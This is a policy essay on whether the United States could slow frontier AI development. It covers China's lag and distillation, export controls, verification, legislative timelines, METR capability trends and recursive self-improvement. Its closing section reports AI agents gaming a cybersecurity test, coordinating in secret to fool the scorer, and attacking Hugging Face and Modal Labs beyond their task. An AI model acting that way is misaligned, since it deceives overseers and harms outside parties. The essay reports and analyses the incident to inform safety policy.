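American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect people who are harvesting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the harvested data by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around the new defences. ChinaTalk describes some existing workarounds. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through overseas proxies, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Code is especially hard to protect, because customers have to see it and can test whether it works.

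Followers also benefit from research papers, gossip and staff who change jobs. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Training data and practice tasks get cheaper over time, so a company that waits a few months can pay much less for what the leaders bought.

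### Thirteen months without drafting?

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if their developers couldn't draft. The second figure comes mainly from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which reasons as follows:

1. The leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even including the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.
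2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 months of that.

This leaves 6.5 months, close to the gap Epoch AI observed.

The ratio of 16 is uncertain, and the estimated lead depends heavily on it. Sixteen is four doublings, so the estimate implies that each doubling of computing power adds about three and a quarter months to the lead. The AI Futures Project has used a ratio of about five for the United States as a whole. At the same rate per doubling, that gives a lead of 7.5 months, which is almost exactly the observed gap, so distillation would not be needed to explain a difference between the two. Comparing leading companies is probably more relevant than comparing whole countries, since many chips in both countries are used for other work.

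The conversion into months assumes that the past relationship between computing power and capability will continue. If AI starts doing most AI research, a given advantage in chips could be worth much more or less than it is today.

The distillation figure is the weakest part because it relies on sparse evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments. Saif Khan, a technology policy researcher, told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation, but he also writes for the Institute for Progress, so his estimate may not be independent. The close match with Epoch AI's figure doesn't confirm much either. If the true gap is nine months, as ChinaTalk's allowance for unreleased models implies, distillation would need to account for only about four of the 13 months. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months, so without it China would be more than 15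 months behind. Different combinations of these figures give anything from seven to 16 months.

### If the United States limits computing power or methods

ChinaTalk considers two ways the United States might act alone. In one, the government slows the growth of capabilities itself by limiting what companies put into development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead this way, but probably not all of it.

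This is because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so giving up a large share of computing power causes a relatively short delay. The table applies the three-and-a-quarter-month figure to cuts of different sizes. One of the last two columns assumes that drafting always recovers half of the lead, and the other assumes that it always recovers 6.5 months until the follower draws level.

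| Computing power given up | Advantage left | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting recovers half | Lead if drafting recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| Three-quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | 0 |

Halving American companies' computing power would delay them by about three months. If drafting recovers half of the lead, Chinese companies would also be delayed by about a month and a half, because they would have less to copy. The United States would then lose one month of its lead for every two months of delay. If drafting instead recovers a fixed 6.5 months, Chinese companies would not slow at all, and the United States would lose a full month of its lead for every month of delay.

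A single cut would also delay progress only once. When American companies resumed adding chips at the usual rate, their models would improve as fast as before, but a few months behind the old schedule. A lasting slowdown would need limits that kept tightening relative to the old trend, and if China ignored them, the American lead would eventually disappear.

Limits on methods are harder to assess this way. If American companies stopped using AI to automate research and Chinese companies did not, the Chinese companies could gain an advantage that grew over time, and nobody knows how fast. But automated research still needs computing power for experiments, so a shortage of chips would hold them back.

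### If American companies release models later

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies keep building models at full speed but test them for longer before release. The companies still have their most capable models on schedule, so this isn't a slowdown. The extra testing protects the public from problems that testing can find, but not from what a model might do while its developer uses it internally.

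If American companies delay releasing their models, the effect on their lead over China depends almost entirely on how much Chinese developers rely on American releases. Suppose that American companies hold every model back for another six months, and that Chinese models start out seven months behind. If Chinese developers rely heavily on new American releases, they fall about six months further behind. The true gap, which counts unreleased models, grows to 13 months, while the gap between released models stays at seven. If they don't rely on American releases at all, the true gap stays at seven months, but the gap between released models shrinks to one.

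In that second case, China would seem to have almost caught up, although nothing had changed inside the laboratories. Voters and politicians who saw only the released models might demand that American companies speed up. A government planning long delays would therefore need a credible way to show people how good the unreleased models were, preferably without revealing to China how to build them.

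### How China could overtake anyway

Chinese companies might need less computing power than the estimate assumes. DeepSeek has invented efficient methods that developers elsewhere admire, and more than half of the world's leading AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at a major conference. ChinaTalk doubts that this favours China overall, arguing that American companies can run more experiments and can adopt Chinese inventions too. This is a good reply for inventions that Chinese companies publish, as they often do, but it would be weaker if they began keeping their best methods secret.

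Theft of a model's weights could remove the American lead overnight. Delaying release doesn't protect against this and might increase the risk, since there would be more unreleased models to steal. A slowdown would make a theft more damaging to the United States, because the stolen model would stay close to the frontier for longer.

China could also obtain more chips. DeepSeek is trying to move its work from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), though he was defending his own government's policy. If he is right, Chinese chips are unlikely to close the gap during a slowdown of a year or two, but they could during one that lasts a decade.

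Followers might also keep going after they reach the frontier. If American companies stopped completely, Chinese developers could, by ChinaTalk's figures, use drafting to match the best American models in about seven months. To go further, they would need their own computing power, which alone would have brought them to that level only after about 13 months. They might therefore spend several months level with the Americans before they could pass them.

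At least one Chinese founder expects copying to reach this limit. Zhang Yiming, who founded ByteDance, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports two explanations for the ban: he wants to avoid angering the White House, and he thinks distillation can keep closing the gap but makes it difficult to surpass Claude. If more companies follow him, China may fall further behind at first and then depend less on American progress.

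The two countries might also not stay level for long. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese companies have copied American ones most in coding, where the gap between them is smallest, and a model that codes well can help build its successor. A Chinese developer that caught up by copying might then be able to use its own model to move ahead independently.

### Export controls and a slowdown

Export controls can give the United States more time to slow by limiting China's computing power. By the conversion above, halving Chinese companies' computing power would add about three months to the US lead if those companies weren't drafting. Anthropic argues that closing loopholes in the controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would gain commercially from both measures, but 24 months isn't absurd if China without drafting would already be about 13 months behind.

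The controls became stricter on 19 November 2026, when a new American rule took effect restricting the renting of chips as well as their purchase. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent company. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts serving such customers. The Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to chips.

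A court might strike down the rule on remote access to advanced AI chips if it decides that the Commerce Department needed a new law to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to say its export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, and that it had asked Congress for a law to change that.

Controls can also make a joint slowdown harder. China's foreign and commerce ministries oppose the rental rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China could restrict its exports of minerals such as gallium and germanium. Some American documents recommend controls to keep the United States ahead, which supports the view of any Chinese official who believes the United States wants a slowdown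 for the same reason. But if China expects to fall further behind, it has more reason to accept a joint limit. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to extend the lead partly because they think it would give the United States more leverage in negotiations.

A longer lead over China might not persuade Americans to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. She thinks their anxiety about China comes from much more than measured capabilities, so they will keep finding reasons to get further ahead first. If she is right, a government serious about slowing should say in advance how large a lead it needs. Otherwise, it may try to protect each month of lead it gains instead of using that time to slow down.

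### What China says about slowing

China's government has not endorsed the American calls for a slowdown, and a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed them in September as fearmongering, TechRadar reports. But when Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither statement commits China to slowing down or rules it out.

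The founders of China's leading companies have mostly talked about catching up. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it learned to originate as well as imitate. Such remarks show that Chinese developers want to lead, but we can't infer from them what the companies would do if both governments asked them to slow. The Chinese government could probably make them comply.

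### Talks since September

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Bessent later said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

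Bessent also said Trump and Xi had agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that humans must always take part in major military decisions that involve AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. Trump said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would begin. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

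None of these measures would slow AI development. The military understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, and the incident channel would help only after something had gone wrong. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that before the channel can work, each government must first require its companies to report serious incidents, and then the two must agree on which ones to share and assign technical staff. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

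The talks could still prepare for a larger agreement. A government that would slow if its rival did, as in a stag hunt, needs reliable information about that rival, and officials who already exchange incident reports could build on that exchange to get it. Trump's promise of joint guardrails also departs from his usual treatment of limits on AI as a help to China.

### Checking that the other side has slowed

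Inspectors would have to check different things depending on what the two countries agreed to limit. To enforce a limit on computing power, they would need to know where the advanced chips are and whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run. Carlsmith thinks the very specific supply chain behind these chips offers real leverage.

Small violations of such a limit might not matter much. If each doubling of computing power is worth about three months, a country would have to hide as many chips as it had declared to gain three months. That would be difficult if the limit still allowed huge data centres, but easier if it allowed only small clusters, since one more small cluster would double the total. Strict limits therefore need much more thorough inspection than loose ones.

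Export controls can both help and hinder this work. The new rental rule encourages suppliers to keep records of who uses foreign data centres, which could help inspectors find Chinese companies' computing power outside China. But controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which would not appear in American sales records. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories or data that only China could provide.

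A ban on using AI to automate AI research would be much harder to verify. A company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon. To tell the difference, inspectors would need to see what the chips were doing, which companies treat as a commercial secret and governments may treat as a military secret. Inspectors who saw enough to confirm compliance might also learn how to improve their own country's models.

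A promise to delay releases would be easy to check, because everyone can see when a model comes out. But checking it wouldn't show what a company or an army was using in private.

Fist and colleagues recommend developing technology that would let countries that don't trust each other confirm what their data centres are doing. Carlsmith mentions a cruder possibility, in which countries build data centres so that a rival could easily attack them if cooperation broke down. Each side could then punish cheating without waiting for an international body to act. But each side would still have to detect the cheating first, and both would have to leave some of their most valuable property exposed to an enemy.

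## Is there time to arrange a slowdown once powerful AI is close?

A binding slowdown needs rules and people to enforce them, and arranging both takes time because some steps must wait for others. A government could hire inspectors faster by paying them more, but it couldn't tell them what to inspect until somebody had written the rules. If AI improves a great deal in the meantime, a slowdown that people start to organise only once powerful AI is close may come too late.

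The steps usually run in this order:

1. Researchers gather evidence that a danger is real and near.
2. Enough politicians, companies or countries agree on what to limit.
3. Legislators turn the agreement into a law, or negotiators turn it into a treaty that countries then ratify.
4. An agency receives a budget and hires people who understand AI.
5. The agency sets up measurements, such as records of how much computing power each company uses.
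6. It investigates possible violations and punishes violators, who may appeal to the courts.

Some of these steps can overlap. An agency can design its measurements while it is still hiring, and legislators can draft a bill before they have the votes to pass it. But they can't write a good rule until they know what it has to prevent. Amodei gives this as one reason Anthropic asked only for transparency laws in 2023 and 2024. Nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the worst ones.

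Even the first step, assessing the risks of current models, takes months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings a week later, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The public learned this 16 weeks after 15 July. By then, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

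### How long laws and treaties take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states agreed on its main content in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, had to comply from August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the law. The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models because it came 19 months before ChatGPT, so legislators had to add them later.

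Arms control treaties have taken about as long. The United States presented a draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1965. Countries began signing it in July 1968, and it entered into force in March 1970. The International Atomic Energy Agency then took about another year to settle what its inspectors could check. That agency had existed since 1957, whereas an AI treaty might have to create a new agency.

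A single state can move faster. Scott Wiener introduced SB 53, California's transparency law for AI developers, in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. But he had already spent much of 2024 on a stricter bill that the governor vetoed. A transparency law is also easier to arrange than a limit on training.

A US federal law that limits training and sets up an agency to enforce it would probably take longer than SB 53, but it wouldn't have to take as long as the AI Act. Two years would be fairly quick for such a law.

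### How far AI could advance in the meantime

METR's best-known measure of progress is the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have the model attempt the same ones. They then fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that would take a person two hours.

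When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, it found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. A doubling time of four months lies within that range. At that rate, a law that takes two years spans six doublings, so the length of task AI can complete grows by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

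| Doubling time | Growth during a one-year process | Growth during a two-year process |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 4 times | 13 times |
| 131 days | 7 times | 48 times |
| Four months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 89 days | 17 times | 295 times |

METR's researchers updated the measure again in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Even if it doubled only every four months, models would handle tasks of 64 working weeks by late 2028. If legislators started writing a law now with today's models in mind, it would apply to very different models by the time it took effect.

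The newest readings are also the least reliable. In January, METR's set included only 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, and METR had timed people on just five of them and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, but the confidence interval ran from 170 to 729. Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. The November update adds much longer tasks, but their lengths are again estimates. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues acknowledge that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

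The time horizon is also based mostly on tasks that a computer can grade. METR's researchers asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Progress looks slower in real work than on METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's tests, the best models reach about the same success rate on tasks more than ten times as long. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's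 trend would predict. He argues that such data discredit forecasts of imminent superintelligence.

Naam has a good case that the benchmark overstates what AI can do at work, but OpenAI's figures still show rapid improvement. Its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At a 23% success rate, then, the length of task they could handle at least doubled in seven months. Even doubling every seven months would multiply that length by about 11 over two years.

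### Could AI shorten the time left?

Recursive self-improvement could make the period when powerful AI is close shorter than past trends suggest. If progress continued at the old pace, powerful AI might be four years away. If AI doubled that pace and it then held steady, powerful AI would be two years away. If the pace started at double and kept doubling every year, powerful AI would be about 15 months away. A law that takes two years would come two years before powerful AI in the first case, at the same time in the second, and about nine months after it in the third.

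One company may already have doubled its pace of AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, measured on the company's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, but considers that figure very uncertain.

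In September, Anthropic had reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, that it saw no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI. The two findings are closer than they seem. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. METR's figure of 1.9 includes every cause of the acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. METR also counted newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

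Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said publishing it could give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That fear is reasonable, but without the evidence, legislators have to trust METR's judgment from the first step. METR warns that the index may exaggerate real progress because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that the years before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

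Individual researchers report much larger gains. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. If the estimates were accurate, something other than researchers' time must be limiting the company's progress, since its models were improving only about twice as fast.

OpenAI's data suggest that some of the difficulty lies in launching training runs and writing code for the systems that run finished models. Its agents succeeded at only 35% of tasks that involved the first and 25% of those that involved the second, compared with 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. Its researchers still value the agents highly. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months.

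Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only the easy ones. If agents make only the easy improvements to AI, each new model may bring a burst of progress that ends when those improvements run out.

For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement has to help enough with finding the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. In their calibration, that happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

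- The first is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency here means how little computing power a given capability needs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is 1.
- The second is how much better methods raise capability. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to Epoch AI's index, so this number is 6.5. (The 2.7 is the constant *e*, which the mathematics uses as its unit of growth.)
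- The third is how much one more point on the index raises the productivity of AI research.

The third number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 9%, based on how much companies say AI helps their engineers. The product is then about 0.6, too low for the acceleration to sustain itself. AI would still speed up research, but the speed-up would level off unless companies kept adding people and chips.

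That conclusion could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and the other values stay the same, the first number becomes ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also think the 9% has been rising. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

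Progress can accelerate even if each discovery is harder than the last. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could speed up its own development, gave an example in a 2023 talk. One AI researcher spends three months writing three papers, which make it efficient enough to run two copies of itself on the same chips. If the next doubling in efficiency takes four papers, the two copies finish them in two months and progress speeds up, but if it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows down. Progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before. His evidence from image-recognition software was close to that threshold.

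In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the METR investigation made him expect the full automation of AI research much sooner, but he is less sure that a runaway acceleration would follow. AI labour has already doubled the pace without a shortage of computing power for experiments, which counts against the strictest theories about bottlenecks, but he thinks a shortage could still arise later.

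Officials might not see an acceleration coming. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), feedback can become self-amplifying before progress visibly speeds up, and rapid progress can also occur without self-amplifying feedback. A government that waits for clear proof may therefore start gathering votes for a slowdown with much less time left than it expects.

Some forecasts leave too little time for ordinary legislation. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause. thezvi considers superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility but less likely than not, and warns against any plan that works only if superintelligence arrives that soon.

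### Limits on computing power wear out

Delay also weakens limits on computing power, because training methods keep improving. Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, and a limit takes effect two years after legislators draft it. Developers could then stay within the limit and still train models that would have needed nine times as much computing power when the limit was drafted.

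Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of this rate. Some cover only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, and others cover every method that affects capability.

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | What the estimate covers | Operations needed after two years, starting from 10²⁶ | Years until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pre-training of small models | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 |
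| 2.5-fold | Pre-training of frontier models | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 |
| 3-fold | Pre-training | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 |
| 3.5-fold | All methods | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 |
| 10-fold | All methods | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 |

The lowest estimate is the least relevant here, because a slowdown concerns frontier models. The last column uses 10²⁵ because that is the threshold in the Sanders bill. Reaching the 10²⁴ limit in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would take twice as long. Recursive self-improvement could shorten all of these periods. If it doubled the pace at which methods improve, the compute needed would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold, and a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations would need only about 1.2 × 10²⁴ two years later.

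A law could let an agency lower the threshold each year, but the agency would have to know how fast methods were improving. Outsiders have only uncertain estimates of how much computing power developers have used to train their models since 2024, so the agency would need the companies' own records.

A limit on individual training runs also leaves most research unrestricted. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, and experiments used the rest. A limit on a company's total computing power would restrict those experiments too, so developers would probably find new methods more slowly. The estimates in the table come from years when companies were rapidly adding chips, so they may overstate how quickly a strict limit on total computing power would lose its effect.

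### Chips and power stations take time too

AI developers also have to wait for some steps to finish before they can start others. They can't use chips until they are made, or run a data centre until it has electricity. In 2025, Epoch AI expected longer construction times to slow the growth of computing power. Past trends suggested that a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster of chips around 2030, but Epoch AI thought the delays would push that back to about 2035. If so, they might give governments some of the time they need to arrange a slowdown.

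It would be risky to rely on shortages of chips and power to leave time for a slowdown. Epoch AI thought companies could keep increasing the computing power of their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by taking chips from other work. Companies can also build data centres faster than usual. xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, when one or two years was typical. Anthropic's models began improving faster without faster growth in training compute, so chips and power were evidently not limiting the pace. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion.

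Long training runs may not cause much delay either. Davidson gives the example of a company whose training methods have become 10,000 times as efficient. It could train its next model for one month instead of three, using a third of the computing power, and still keep a gain of more than 3,000 times.

### How fast governments can act in an emergency

Governments can act within days if they already have the legal power and know what to stop. On 13 March 2019, three days after the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every aircraft of that type in the country. The agency already had the authority, the staff and a register of the planes. Amodei wants a system for AI modelled on the agency, with compulsory testing and a government power to block or reverse the release of dangerous models. The United States would have to build most of that system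 before using it in an emergency.

Congress can also act quickly. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That November he signed a law creating an agency to take over airport security, with a year to put federal screeners in place. The agency met the deadline, but by then about 14 months had passed since the attacks. If AI's time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow about elevenfold in that time. The agency could also train most of its recruits fairly quickly, whereas few people can judge whether a frontier model is safe, and many of them already work for the model's developer.

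Governments can finish even a treaty quickly. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to finish an agreement banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and it entered into force that October. But the three countries had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and they left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. A limit on AI research inside data centres would raise the same problem, though a promise to delay releases would be easier to check from outside.

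A president can act without waiting for Congress. In October 2023 President Biden used a Cold War law on industrial production to order companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and gave officials 90 days to put the requirement in place. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. An order to stop training for a few months could give Congress time to pass a more lasting law, but the president would first have to believe there was an emergency.

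## How far does growing awareness of risk make slowing easier?

Risk awareness is the only factor on Stein-Perlman's list that should make a slowdown easier as AI improves, and it has grown. In 2023 most American policymakers thought of AI as a consumer app. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. But worry slows AI only if someone who can affect its development acts on it, and worried people often disagree about what to do.

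### Who would have to act

Developers could choose to slow down, but their leaders would need to take the danger seriously and believe either that their company could withstand a delay or that rivals would accept one too. Employees could put pressure on less worried leaders. Researchers with rare skills have the most leverage, but only if many of them act together, because a company can manage without any one researcher.

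Voters could reward candidates who promise limits on AI. For that to matter, they have to care about AI enough to change their vote and know which candidate would limit what they fear. Frightened officials can act without waiting for voters, but they have to blame the AI to respond by limiting it. An official who blames a cyberattack on criminals or a foreign government will probably ask for stronger defences, which may well include more powerful AI.

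Insurers could press developers to adopt safeguards by charging careless ones more, and customers such as banks could refuse to buy models that no outsider had tested. But both would need a reliable way to measure the danger, and customers have little say over models that a company hasn't released. Insurers pay only what a developer legally owes, so their premiums would not reflect damage too large for anyone to pay for.

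### Fear of AI and fear of losing the race

People can learn from the same news that AI could cause grave harm, which gives them a reason to slow it down, and that it could win wars or dominate markets, which gives them a reason to get it first.

The second lesson can cancel the first, as the earlier example of two racing companies shows. Each company valued a win by the other at 0.3, and neither would gain by breaking a joint slowdown once the risk of catastrophe from rushing passed 41.5%. If both come to think AI is so powerful that a rival's win would be worth nothing to them, a shared outcome is worth 0.5 instead of 0.65, and the threshold rises to 55%. Their estimate of the risk would then have to rise by more than 13 percentage points to make a slowdown as stable as it was before.

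A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, has argued that governments face a "valley of doom" for this reason. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A government that pays little attention to advanced AI can still slow it for ordinary reasons, such as fear for jobs or children. An accident or a persuasive adviser might also convince it that AI threatens humanity.
2. As officials learn more, they realise that advanced AI might let one country overpower all the others. They start to see the rival country as the threat instead of the AI, and national survival overrides other concerns.
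3. In this valley, only a national security argument can still produce a slowdown. Officials would have to accept that superintelligence endangers their country whoever builds it, including their own companies.
4. A government that fully accepts this leaves the valley and may do more to slow AI than a less informed one ever would.

The contributor thinks the argument in the third step is fragile, because officials might reject it if they believed that their own data centres were safe from attack or that China had secret ones. Earlier attempts at arms control have had mixed results. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, but the plan failed because of rivalry with the Soviet Union, even though both governments understood how destructive the bomb was. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit their missile defences.

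President Trump treats AI as a contest with China and has called warnings about the technology a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release.

The rest of the American government fits this pattern less well. Members of both parties have sponsored bills to restrain AI, and several states have passed laws, even though politicians have talked about a race with China for years. A president can be in the valley while legislators are not, so it is misleading to assume that a whole government's views change together. The valley also depends on officials learning about AI's power before its danger, and they might never enter it if they learned about both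 at once.

Stein-Perlman had a similar worry about *warning signs*, events that make a risk from AI visible to people who had not taken it seriously. He expected them mostly to help slow AI, but he thought some might show AI's power without its danger and make people more eager to have it. He also thought others might alarm researchers but not governments or the public.

### The Hugging Face incident

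The most important warning sign so far came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent must exploit a given weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some tasks were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended. Most of the agents later involved in the incident ran on an unreleased experimental OpenAI model.

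OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within four hours they had worked out how to produce the correct code for any task without solving it. However, they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would check how they got the code and fail them for cheating.

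Hundreds of agents then worked together on ways to fool the scorer. One became a coordinator and gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. On 11 July, some of the agents began attacking Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 eventually joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned task. They also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

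OpenAI did not notice for about a week that its own AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether its own data was affected. An internal alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July. The company found evidence that its agents were involved on 20 July and admitted responsibility on 21 July.

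The incident is hard to dismiss as a marketing stunt, because the victim announced it before OpenAI knew it was responsible. The later investigation was also fairly independent. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

The findings have limits. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the breach, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Because there were so many records, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR also admits that, while drafting, it considered whether the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

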